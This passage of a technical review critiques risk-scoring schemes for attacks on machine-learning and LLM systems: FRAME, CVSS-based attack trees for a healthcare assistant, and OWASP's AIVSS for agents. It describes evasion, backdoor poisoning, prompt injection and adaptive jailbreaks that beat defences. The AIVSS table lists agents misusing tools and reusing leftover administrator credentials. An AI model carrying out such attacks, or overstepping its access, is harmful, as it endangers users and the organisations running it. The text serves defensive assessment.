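Shapira and colleagues describe one case in detail. An online shop uses a model to score the quality of buyers' reviews and displays the highest-scoring ones first. The attacker poses as a buyer and submits reviews. These are the five highest scores, before and after the owner applies adversarial retraining:

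| Attack | Original score | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion by trial and error | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Evasion using a substitute model | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Slowing the system down, guided by response times | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system down, using a substitute model | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Model extraction | 2.682 | 2.682 |

In the first attack, the fake buyer submits many versions of a review and notes where each appears on the page, until one reaches the top. In the second, the attacker trains a substitute model on reviews copied from the site and uses it to find wording that should score well. The owners agreed that these two were the greatest risks because they could mislead buyers and damage sellers. They worried less about delays, which users or administrators would soon notice.

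FRAME calculates the scores after retraining with a simple rule:

New score = old score × success rate after retraining

Both evasion attacks have an assumed success rate of 30% after retraining, and 5.984 × 0.3 is 1.795. But the old score already contains a success rate, so this rule multiplies by two of them. Suppose an attack has a score of 6.0, of which 0.8 is the success rate, and retraining lowers that rate to 0.3:

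Published rule: 6.0 × 0.3 = 1.80

Replacing the old rate: 6.0 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 2.25

The published rule understates the remaining risk by 20%. The error is larger for attacks that seldom worked before retraining. If an attack's success rate was 30% before retraining and is still 30% afterwards, retraining had no effect, yet the rule cuts the score by 70%. The multiplication would be correct only if the 30% were the share of previously successful attacks that still work, but Shapira and colleagues define it as the attack's success rate after retraining.

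### Six systems and three experts

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems in use at different organisations. Developers or researchers who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, then told the team whether they agreed that FRAME's top five attacks were the most serious. Three experts in attacks on machine learning also read a description of each system and FRAME's output, discussed them, and filled in one joint assessment, which included a rating out of 10 for how accurately the ranking reflected real risk.

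| System | Top-ranked attack | Score | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review scoring for an online shop | Evasion | 5.984 | 9 |
| Malware classifier for email | Evasion | 7.48 | 9 |
| Traffic control in a mobile network | Poisoning with a backdoor | 7.0 | 10 |
| Image-quality ranking for a shop's catalogue | Evasion | 7.48 | 8 |
| Beam control on a communications satellite | Evasion | 7.389 | 10 |
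| Product relevance in shop searches | Evasion | 5.984 | 8 |

A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted through the training data, that makes the model behave as the attacker wants whenever it appears in the input. The owners broadly agreed with the rankings throughout. The experts' overall ratings averaged 9 out of 10, and their ratings of the individual top-five attacks averaged 9.2 for the accuracy of the score and 8.9 for relevance.

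These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the experts saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it, and people find it easier to accept a sensible list than to produce the same list unaided. The experts also answered jointly, so the ratings don't show how much they disagreed. The owners were judging a ranking based on their own answers, so anyone who had just rated wrong outputs as the worst harm would agree that attacks causing wrong outputs should rank first. The experts who weighted attacks for Bitton and colleagues at least gave their judgements before there was a result to approve.

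FRAME ranks evasion by trial and error first for five of the six systems, so a fixed list with that attack at the top would have matched FRAME's top rank for those five without a questionnaire. The lower ranks do reflect the answers to some extent. For example, two privacy attacks made the top five for the email classifier, where regulation makes a leak costly. No test compared FRAME with a fixed list.

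Shapira and colleagues interpret low ratings in a way that makes failure harder to detect. In the product-relevance system, an attack that reconstructs training data ranked fifth, with a score of about 1.5, and the experts rated its relevance at 2 out of 10. The researchers count this as agreement because both numbers are low. That is reasonable for the score, but the attack still appeared on a list of the five greatest threats.

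The evaluation shows that specialists found the output plausible. It included no trial attacks on the six systems and used no records of real attacks, so it remains unknown whether an attack scored 6 succeeds more often or does more damage than one scored 3.

### Checking the formulas against the published scores

The six results offer some evidence about which impact formula the software uses. The same evasion attack, which FRAME links to a single harm, scored 7.48 for two systems and 5.984 for two others, and 5.984 is exactly 0.8 × 7.48. The repaired formula gives this ratio if the owners of the first two systems chose the highest level of harm, worth 1, and the owners of the other two chose the next level, worth 0.8. Under the printed formula, evasion would have to do less harm to the systems with the higher scores.

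The first repair is more likely than the alternative of changing the minus signs to plus signs, so that each harm multiplies the score by 1 + h. The alternative would explain why FRAME needs a ceiling of 10, since scores under the first repair can never exceed 10. It could also produce the same ratio, with harms rated 0.6 and 1, but 0.6 would be a modest rating for attacks that the review system's owners called their greatest risk.

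The four scores also bear on whether an owner can compare two systems. Rescaling makes each attack's feasibility relative to the other attacks in the assessment. Suppose three attacks have feasibilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01:

| Change to the system | First attack | Second attack | Third attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| All three attacks ten times harder | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Only the first attack ten times harder | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

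Making the whole system ten times harder to attack does not change any attack's value. Fixing only the first weakness raises the second attack's value from 0.62 to 1, although the second attack is no easier than before. The third attack always gets a value of zero, even though it is possible.

If min and max come from each system separately, as the formula's wording suggests, a score of 7 for one system and 5 for another doesn't mean that the first is more exposed. Using the same fixed limits for every system would remove the problem. The published scores fit separate limits well. If evasion was the most feasible attack on all four systems, N was 1, and a success rate of 74.8% gives

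10 × 1 × 0.748 × 1 = 7.48

10 × 1 × 0.748 × 0.8 = 5.984

On this reading, the 18 questions about conditions had no effect on the top score, and the search for matching papers produced the same success rate for emails, images and text, although FRAME is supposed to adapt the rate to the system. The reading can't be confirmed from the scores, because four owners with identical answers could get the same pattern under fixed limits. The same figures suggest that the score for trial-and-error evasion after retraining should be 10 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 2.4, not 1.795. The attack would still rank below those that slow the system down.

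Shapira and colleagues compare scores across systems. They attribute the satellite's high scores to the demands of real-time operation, and they suggest that a company with several models could merge the lists into one ranked by score. With separate limits for each model, the merged list could rank the easiest attack on a well-protected model above a serious threat to a poorly protected one.

Rescaling causes two smaller problems. If no attack on a system can be carried out physically, every physical feasibility is zero, so max equals min and the formula divides by zero. The software presumably skips the physical mode in such cases. Also, whenever some attack is impossible, the rescaled values depend on the size of ε, which the paper doesn't give. With one impossible attack and two others at 0.5 and 0.05, the 0.05 is rescaled to 0.63 if ε is a thousandth and to 0.82 if it is a millionth.

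A later paper, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), also judges whether attacks are feasible given a system's defences, but states that the result "must not be interpreted as probability, likelihood, or forecast of occurrence." That caution should also apply to FRAME, because a rescaled logarithm multiplied by a success rate is not a probability.

### Where the success rates come from

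To build the dataset, Shapira and colleagues searched Google Scholar for combinations of attack types and fields, and kept papers from a list of leading conferences and journals. They used GPT-4o to extract a record for every attack in each paper, with the attacked model, the attacker's knowledge, and the success rate in digital and physical tests. They used a second prompt to check unclear entries.

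Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers and cybersecurity for 21%. White-box attacks make up 52% of the records. More than 80% of the records concern attacks on integrity, and only 4% concern attacks on availability. Among records on text models, 94% concern integrity and most of the rest concern privacy. Slowing down the review model is an attack on availability, so its scores of 2.849 and 2.737 probably depend on results from other fields, which enter through the looser batches. FRAME's output doesn't show this to the owner, and the data isn't precise enough to justify three decimal places.

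The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. With a sample that small, the margin of error is up to about 0.11 either way. The average also doesn't separate harmless mistakes, such as a wrong publication venue, from a wrong success rate, which would directly affect a score.

Even a perfectly copied success rate may not mean the same thing as the next one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined published tests of jailbreaks and found that some count one attempt per request while others count a request as broken if any of hundreds of attempts works. In one comparison, the researchers gave one method a single try and the other 392. An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries with a probability of

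1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98

FRAME does not extract the number of attempts, so it can average success rates of 1% and 98% that describe the same attack. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that the program judging the outputs can distort the rate. In their example, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

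Research on agents has the same problem. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviewed 34 works and found more than ten incompatible measures of success. Only 32.4% of them tested on the real web.

### From papers to deployed systems

Published attacks can succeed much less often against commercial products than in the original papers. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports 30 tests of known attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars on sale. Only two of the 30 had any effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. If such an attack were the most feasible one on a system and the owner rated the harm at 0.8, the FRAME score would be 4.1 with the published rate and 0.5 with the measured one. Results varied widely between commercial systems, though, and some were more vulnerable than the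 academic models.

Other attacks partly carry over to systems they weren't designed against. For *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024), researchers altered images to fool four academic detectors and then submitted them to HIVE, a commercial detector whose workings they couldn't see. On one set of images, HIVE's AUROC (100 is perfect, 50 is guessing) fell from 100 to 73.8.

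With defences, the error is usually in the opposite direction, because researchers often test a defence with attacks designed before it existed, while a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts how adapted attacks repeatedly defeated defences for machine-learning models. Carlini and Wagner broke ten methods of detecting altered inputs by tailoring their attacks to each one, and later teams did the same to many other defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two similar 2025 studies of language models. Zhan and colleagues got past eight defences against indirect prompt injection more than half the time, and Nasr and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against twelve published defences.

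Tests from November 2026 show the same gap. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), researchers used 100 harmful requests to measure a defence that works on both the input and the output:

| Attacker | Requests that succeeded, no defence | Requests that succeeded, layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 33 | 11 |
| Never sees the replies | 70 | 41 |
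| Adapts, with ten attempts | 72 | 48 |

The defence stops two thirds of the otherwise successful attacks when tested with the fixed prompts, but only one third when tested against the adaptive attacker. An attacker who never saw a reply did almost as well, so little of the increase in successful attacks came from learning how the model responded. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested web-browsing agents and found that adaptive attacks raised the share of compromised runs from 36.9% to 69.8% against one defence and from 60.9% to 88.3% against another.

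The figure in FRAME most open to this criticism is the 30% success rate after retraining. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested retraining on models that rank texts, which makes their work the closest match to the review case. Their attacker edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first, with up to 512 rounds of edits and as many as 256 versions in each round. The table gives success rates for models that reorder search results, before and after training against several kinds of attack at once:

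| Attack | Before | After | Average rounds, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and shuffled words | 94.2% | 80.8% | 122; 273 |
| Word swaps suggested by a language model | 93.8% | 92.4% | 87.6; 116 |

Retraining made the attacker work harder but seldom stopped the attack. It worked better against a different attack, in which inserting an unrelated sentence raised a passage's score, cutting the success rate from 21.1% to 0.3%. If retraining cut the success rate against the review model by the same proportion as it did for typos, the top score would fall from 5.984 to 5.13, and evasion would still rank first.

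The laboratory attacker had advantages that a fake buyer lacks, including the model's exact score for every version and more than 100,000 attempts. Tamber and colleagues warn that testing with fewer attempts makes a model look more robust than it is, but fewer attempts may be realistic for someone who has to post each one as a review. The 30% could therefore be about right for a cautious attacker but far too low for one with thousands of accounts.

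Some defences may hold up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that operates outside the language model. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive one 2.6%. The researchers caution that they tried only one weak adaptive attack on one weak model, so the low rate may be due as much to the attack's weakness as to Progent.

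An owner can avoid many of these problems by running the top-ranked attacks on a copy of their own system and using the measured rates in place of the published ones. They would have to decide how many attempts to allow, which for the shop means estimating how many reviews a fake buyer could post before somebody noticed. FRAME's questionnaire has no question about this, and the three experts recommended adding one.

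## A healthcare assistant scored with attack trees and borrowed CVE records

FRAME needs an owner who can answer 33 questions about a working system. While a system is still being designed, nobody knows which software versions it will run or how its servers will be set up. Nagaraja and Bahsi wrote *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (March 2026) for this early stage. They score attack paths against a healthcare assistant. Because the assistant has no known vulnerabilities yet, they take CVSS answers from CVE records for comparable flaws in other products.

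### The assistant and three attacker goals

The assistant is a representative design and not one hospital's product. It answers questions from patients and clinicians, and it has five parts:

- a web application, where users type their questions
- a healthcare platform, which stores the electronic health records
- an orchestrator, the agent that plans tasks, calls tools and keeps intermediate results
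- external resources, such as translators and clinical knowledge bases
- the language model, which writes the answer from prompts the orchestrator prepares

The attacker has one of three goals: to interfere with care, to leak health records or to block access to them. Interfering with care could mean changing a diagnosis or a treatment suggestion, for example, and blocking access to records could be dangerous in an emergency. Nagaraja and Bahsi had already listed threats to each part of the assistant, using ATLAS, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and conventional attacks such as credential theft. They arrange these threats into one attack tree per goal.

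### Attack–defence trees

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into smaller steps. Like an attack graph, it joins steps with OR or AND. Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, also describe SAND (sequential AND), where the attacker must complete all the steps in a set order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) formally defined SAND.

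In one of Budde and Stoelinga's examples, a thief wants a PIN code. The thief can steal the notebook that contains it, with a probability of 0.07, or carry out a cryptographic attack whose two steps have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01. The two probabilities multiply to 0.0095, so stealing the notebook is the more likely attack. If the numbers were times instead, those of the two steps would be added, because the right rule depends on what the numbers measure.

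An attack–defence tree also contains countermeasures. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) uses the example of a server that an insider, an outsider or a burglar might attack. A properly configured firewall stops the outsider, but the burglar can still steal the server, so the overall attack remains possible. In that calculation, a defence completely blocks the step it counters. Nagaraja and Bahsi instead let a defence make the step harder, which avoids the all-or-nothing protections in ATAG's attack graphs.

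Each attack path has two stages. The preconditions are the footholds an attacker must gain first, and the execution step is the attack they make possible. For instance, before injecting a prompt, the attacker needs some control over what reaches the model, perhaps through a clinician's hijacked account.

Only the goal at the top of each tree has an impact rating. If a step such as hijacking a session had its own impact rating, the calculation would count the harm twice, at the step and at the goal. Rating impact only at the goal also lets the researchers use the same step, with the same score, in several trees. For example, hijacking a session is equally difficult whether it leads to a wrong treatment or a leaked record.

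### Borrowing answers from CVE records

Each step gets a CVSS exploitability value, which requires four answers. Nagaraja and Bahsi look for these in a CVE record that matches the technique and the attacker's position and has published CVSS version 3.1 answers. If several records fit, they use the one whose vulnerability is easiest to exploit.

Where no record matches, they adapt the answers from a flaw with a similar attack surface and note their reasons. Prompt flooding, for example, overloads the model with many or very complex requests. The record they chose for it had no official CVSS version 3.1 answers, so they derived a set with the help of the newer version 4.0.

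Some conditions don't fit CVSS at all. An attacker can extract patients' data from a model only if the model has memorised it, and no CVSS question covers memorisation. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume memorisation has happened when they score the path, so a model that memorised one record gets the same score as one that memorised thousands.

### The rules of combination

Three rules turn the values for single steps into a value for a path. For alternatives, the attacker picks the easiest:

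E(alternatives) = max(E₁, E₂, …)

Where the attacker needs every step, the hardest one decides, whether or not the order matters:

E(required steps) = min(E₁, E₂, …)

The remaining rule sets the execution step's complexity by a majority vote of the preconditions, each of which has "low" or "high" complexity. The execution step gets low complexity if more preconditions are low than high, and high complexity otherwise, including in a tie. The idea is that a stable foothold makes the next step easier than a fragile one does. The other three answers for the execution step don't change, since copying them from the preconditions would count the same obstacle twice.

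A path with preconditions and an execution step therefore gets

E(path) = min(E(preconditions), E(execution step after the vote))

This value takes the place of exploitability in the CVSS formula for unchanged scope.

### The prompt-injection path

The tree for interfering with care has five ways to gain control over the model's input. All five work over a network:

| Way in | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Exploitability |
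|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked user account | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Hijacked user computer | Low | None | None | 3.89 |
| Malicious authorised user | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Stolen API key | Low | Low | Required | 2.07 |
| Intercepted web session | High | None | None | 2.22 |

An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a service. For the hijacked account, the calculation is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84

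The attacker needs only one way in, so the preconditions get the maximum, 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the vote gives the injection low complexity too. The attacker can inject directly, by typing the instruction, or indirectly, through a translator or a knowledge base. Both are worth 3.89. The goal has a high impact on integrity alone, which is worth 3.60:

E(path) = min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89

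Score = 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49 before rounding, and so 7.5

A prompt injection scored alone, with the same impact, also gets 7.5. Adding a foothold before it doesn't change the score, because the method takes the minimum of the two steps' values, which are equal. A path with ten steps at 3.89 each would also score 7.5.

This would be reasonable if exploitability measured the skill an attacker needs, since an attacker who can manage the hardest step can manage the others. But Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to estimate how likely a path is, and every extra step is another chance for the attacker to fail or be noticed. Multiplication, as in the attack graph for the training pipeline, lowers the estimate with each step, but in that graph it made long paths of easy steps look too unlikely.

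### How well the borrowed records fit

The 3.89 for the preconditions depends on one attack route, the hijacked user computer, which in the tree means malware on a clinician's or patient's device. The study borrows three records for this route, all concerning servers or network equipment. NVD's *CVE-2025-22457* describes a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access gateways, and NVD's *CVE-2025-53770* describes one in Microsoft's SharePoint Server. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Erlang/OTP SSH Servers* covers the third.

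An attacker can take over such a server without anybody's help, but malware on a laptop usually requires the owner to open or install something. If the assessor changes user interaction to "required", the hijacked computer falls from 3.89 to 2.84:

E(preconditions) = max(2.84, 2.84, 2.84, 2.07, 2.22) = 2.84

Score = 3.60 + 2.84 = 6.44 before rounding up, and so 6.5

The path drops from "high" to "medium" because of one answer about laptops.

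Even a suitable record may come with more than one set of answers. For the Ivanti flaw, NIST entered low complexity, which gives a score of 3.89, while Ivanti entered high, which gives 2.22. The choice doesn't affect this path, because the study takes the easiest of the three records, but it could decide the result for a step with only one record.

In the attack tree, the account is hijacked through phishing or credential theft. The borrowed record, NVD's *CVE-2025-22222*, concerns VMware Aria Operations, where someone who already has an ordinary account can retrieve a plug-in's credentials. Phishing requires a victim's help but no existing account. The number is still right by coincidence, because CVSS gives "low privileges" and "user interaction required" the same weight, 0.62.

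The score for the stolen API key comes from NVD's *CVE-2024-12012*, a record about a network gateway device that puts session tokens and a hash of the password (a scrambled version of it) into web addresses. An attacker who finds a key in published code wouldn't need a user's help, so the step would score 2.84 instead of 2.07.

The records for the injection itself are more relevant. MITRE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024) describes direct prompt injection in the EmailGPT service. Synopsys, which assigned the CVE number, rated the attack vector "adjacent network", which gives an exploitability score of 2.84, whereas the study uses "network". For indirect injection, the study uses NVD's *CVE-2025-46059*, a flaw in a Gmail component of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. The record is marked as disputed because the supplier blames code that users wrote themselves. EchoLeak would have been a better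 choice, and its undisputed exploitability score is the same 3.89, so the value for the injection step seems sound.

Even a good match suggests only how easy a flaw of this kind is to exploit where it exists, and is no evidence that the assistant will have the flaw. Once the system is running, its owner can replace the borrowed answers with answers for vulnerabilities that testers have found, and drop the steps that turn out to be impossible.

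### Fifteen paths, three scores

Nagaraja and Bahsi scored 15 paths in the same way:

| Goal | Paths that score 7.5 | Other paths |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with care | Prompt injection; poor session management; orchestration errors; model tampering | Intercepted web session, 5.9 |
| Leaking health records | Compromised user session; compromised model session; leakage of training data | None |
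| Blocking access | Orchestrator abuse; resource exhaustion; failure of an external tool; prompt injection; model tampering; abuse of access controls | Prompt flooding, 6.5 |

The 2024 study of 56 attacks criticized CVSS for hardly distinguishing between attacks on language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi accept this for attacks scored in isolation, but argue that scoring whole paths lets CVSS provide "meaningful differentiation where isolation-level metrics cannot." Their own tables contradict this claim, since 13 of the 15 paths have the same score. The paths have only three different scores, compared with 13 among the 56 single attacks.

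This is partly because the impact score never varies. Each goal has one "high" rating, for integrity, confidentiality or availability, and CVSS weights the three equally. Every path therefore has an impact of 3.60, whether the attacker alters a treatment, leaks a record or blocks access to one. The study also sets scope to "unchanged" for every path. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak changed the scope, and an assessor who judged the same of leaking records from the healthcare platform would score that path 8.6.

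The maximum rule does the rest, since one alternative at the exploitability ceiling of 3.89 is enough to put the whole set there. Suppose one borrowed record in five had the highest value. The chance that a set of five independent alternatives contained at least one would be

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

The more ways into the system an assessor lists, the more likely the path is to get the maximum score. Choosing the record of the vulnerability that is easiest to exploit, whenever several records fit, makes this even more likely.

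Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering to a system that is reachable over a network, has no defences yet and faces only serious threats. They also point out that the trees show differences the scores don't. For example, prompt injection depends mainly on users' devices and weak checks on prompts, while orchestration errors depend on missing integrity checks and poorly separated data. These differences are useful to an engineer, who could learn them from drawing the trees without calculating a score.

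Their companion paper does separate the paths. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, rated the five ways of interfering with care on a likelihood scale from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain). They considered how much clinical or procedural knowledge an attacker needs and how difficult the attack is technically. Where they give a range, the higher figure is for insiders or attackers with inside knowledge:

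| Path | Likelihood (1–5) | CVSS exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 3.89 |
| Poor session management | 3–4 | 3.89 |
| Intercepted web session | 3 | 2.22 |
| Orchestration errors | 2–3 | 3.89 |
| Model tampering | 2–3 | 3.89 |

On the likelihood scale, an outsider is more likely to succeed by intercepting a web session than through orchestration errors or model tampering, but CVSS ranks session interception last. The two papers come from the same researchers in the same month. The likelihood ratings look more believable for model tampering, which requires access to the model's files or its training process. The experts who weighted attacks for the training pipeline also ranked poisoning low because of the access it needs. Neither ranking has been independently tested, and the companion paper leaves review by clinicians and security specialists to future work.

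The companion paper also rates impact separately for each kind of harm, then multiplies likelihood by impact. A misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 4 × 5 = 20, corrupted medication advice 4 × 4 = 16, an unauthorised procedure 3 × 4 = 12, and a mix-up of two patients' information 3 × 3 = 9. In the CVSS version, all four harms fall under the goal of interfering with care and share an impact of 3.60.

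### Comparing defences by cost

The study models a defence as a change to one or more CVSS answers. It also gives each defence a cost level from 1 to 4, based on engineering effort, new infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users. A small configuration change is level 1, and an organisation-wide programme is level 4.

Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, is level 3. In the model it raises the privileges needed to hijack an account from low to high, and the exploitability of that step falls from 2.84 to 1.23. The path stays at 3.89, because the attacker can still go through a hijacked computer. Adding defences one at a time, with the study's values, gives:

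| Defences in place | Easiest way in | Path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hijacked computer, 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Multi-factor authentication | Hijacked computer, 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| The same, plus malware protection on users' computers | Malicious user, 2.84 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| The same, plus tighter limits on what each user may do | Hijacked computer or intercepted session, 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |

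Multi-factor authentication changes the score only in the last row. Without it, the hijacked account would still score 2.84 there, and so would the path. An owner who judged each defence by what it achieved on its own would have rejected multi-factor authentication, even though the final score depends on it.

Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four packages for the prompt-injection path:

| Package | Preconditions | Injection | Path | Score | Cost level |
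|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Sessions tied to approved devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Defences on all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Checks on prompts only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Defences on all five ways in, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The comparison suggests that an owner with little money should start with checks on prompts. For orchestration errors, the equivalent packages score 6.5, 5.3, 5.3 and 5.3, so checks on which tasks the orchestrator may run achieve as much as securing all the preconditions.

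The cost column is less helpful because it lists the range of levels in a package rather than their total. Tying sessions to devices is listed at 3, while a package that includes the same measure and several others is listed at 2–3. The study aims to find which defences reduce exploitability most per unit of cost, but this can't be calculated because ranked levels can't be added or divided.

The study's own numbers also allow for cheaper options. Malware protection on users' computers is level 2 and lowers the hijacked computer's score to 2.22. The next-easiest way in scores 2.84, so this measure alone gives the same path score, 6.5, as the level 3 package. The package of prompt checks combines three measures, but complexity has only two values, so once one measure raises it to high, the others don't change the score. The cheapest of the three, a separate marked channel for user input, is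 level 1.

For the same reason, a check on prompts always reduces exploitability by 43% (from 0.77 to 0.44 in the formula), however well it works. The adaptive attacks described earlier suggest that this reduction is too large for some checks.

The minimum rule also gives no credit for a second barrier. Human approval is the most expensive measure, but adding it to defences on all five ways in leaves the path at 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage because it stops an owner from paying twice for the same reduction, though they still recommend approval as a safeguard for high-impact actions. But an attacker who beats the login would still have to get past a clinician, and an estimate of likelihood should reflect that.

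The study gives no credit for monitoring, logging and later audits because they don't make it harder to carry out one successful attack. It applies this principle inconsistently. It counts short-lived session tokens as a defence because they limit the time an attacker has, but ignores frequent replacement of API keys, which has much the same effect.

### When the majority vote lowers the estimate

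Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to treat a tied vote as high complexity. In risk assessment, a conservative assumption normally errs towards overestimating danger, but high complexity lowers the estimate.

In one of the paper's illustrations, an attacker has two ways in, both of low complexity, and the execution step scores 2.84. The owner then hardens one of them. The vote is now tied, so the execution step is rated high-complexity and its score falls to 1.62, even though an attacker who uses the other way in faces the same system as before.

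The vote can also be wrong without a tie. In the prompt-injection path, suppose the owner introduces short-lived session tokens and malware protection on users' computers, both level 2. These raise the complexity of two ways in, and the vote changes from four to one for "low" to three to two for "high". The injection step falls to 2.22, and the path with it:

E(path) = min(2.84, 2.22) = 2.22, for a score of 5.9

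Neither measure affects an authorised user who types a malicious prompt. Scored alone, with its own low complexity, that route still gets min(2.84, 3.89) = 2.84, for a score of 6.5. The path as a whole looks safer than one of the routes it contains.

Finding more ways in can lower the score. If the assessor finds three more for the undefended assistant, all of high complexity, the vote is tied at four each. The injection is then rated high-complexity and the score falls from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the attacker keeps every existing option and gains three.

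The owner can avoid this by scoring each route separately. Each way in then sets the complexity of the injection that follows it, and the path takes the value of its easiest complete route. A fragile foothold still makes the next step harder. The undefended score and the scores for all four prompt injection packages stay the same, so the flaw would affect only owners who chose a different mix of defences or listed different ways in.

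## OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

A CVSS score describes a flaw but not the agent that has it. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises the CVSS score according to ten characteristics of the agent, such as whether it can act without approval or remember earlier sessions. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Spektion, a security company, still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

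Ken Huang wrote version 0.8 with Michael Bargury, Vineeth Sai Narajala, Bhavya Gupta and Tim Marple. Its review board includes security specialists from NIST, Stanford and Anthropic, and the team had more than 1,000 public comments on the previous version to work from. The system covers ten "core risks", each with a scored example:

| Core risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool misuse | An outsider's instructions make an agent infect internal systems through its coding tools |
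| Access control violation | An agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session and goes on using them |
| Cascading failures | A message to a customer-service agent puts the agents behind it into error states |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | An attacker takes over the agent that coordinates the others |
| Identity impersonation | An attacker uses a deepfake identity to extort a chief executive |
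| Memory and context manipulation | An employee poisons the database that a public-relations agent relies on |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | False readings make an agent shut off a city's water |
| Supply chain and dependency risk | A malicious addition to an open-source library takes over the agent's host computer |
| Untraceability | Missing logs make it impossible to reconstruct an incident |
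| Goal and instruction manipulation | An attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant |

OWASP's Top 10 for agents draws largely on this list, so agreement between the two is not independent support for either.

### The case against using CVSS alone

OWASP argues that the same flaw does more damage in an agent than in passive software. Its example is an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. Agents can also chain flaws on their own, turn ordinary language into actions on other systems, and behave differently when given the same input twice. An earlier OWASP document, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, also says that models change through retraining and that CVSS leaves out social harms such as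 discrimination.

Part of this argument is weaker against CVSS version 4.0, which AIVSS requires as its starting point. Version 4.0 measures harm to other systems separately, so an assessor can already count the emailed data. In the tool-misuse example, OWASP rates the CVSS impact "high" because the agent can run code and reach internal development tools. It then adds full marks for the agent's tools and for its links to other agents, which counts much the same capabilities twice. The argument is stronger for characteristics that CVSS doesn't measure, such as long-term memory.

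### The equation and its ten factors

The assessor rates each of the ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the ratings. Version 0.8 then calculates an uplift, called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and the final score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + AARS) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default threat multiplier is 0.97 and the default mitigation factor is 1.00, unless the assessor has reason to choose otherwise. The final score is rounded to the nearest tenth, with halves rounded up, and the severity bands are the same as in CVSS.

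| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Ordinary language for questions and retrieval | Ordinary language drives plans and tools |
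| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same behaviour | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited switching | Takes on roles freely or crosses between customers' accounts |
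| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

An assessor can't use an existing CVSS version 3.1 score directly in OWASP's system. Both published scores for EchoLeak are version 3.1, so someone would have to rescore that flaw first.

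### A poisoned database and two agents

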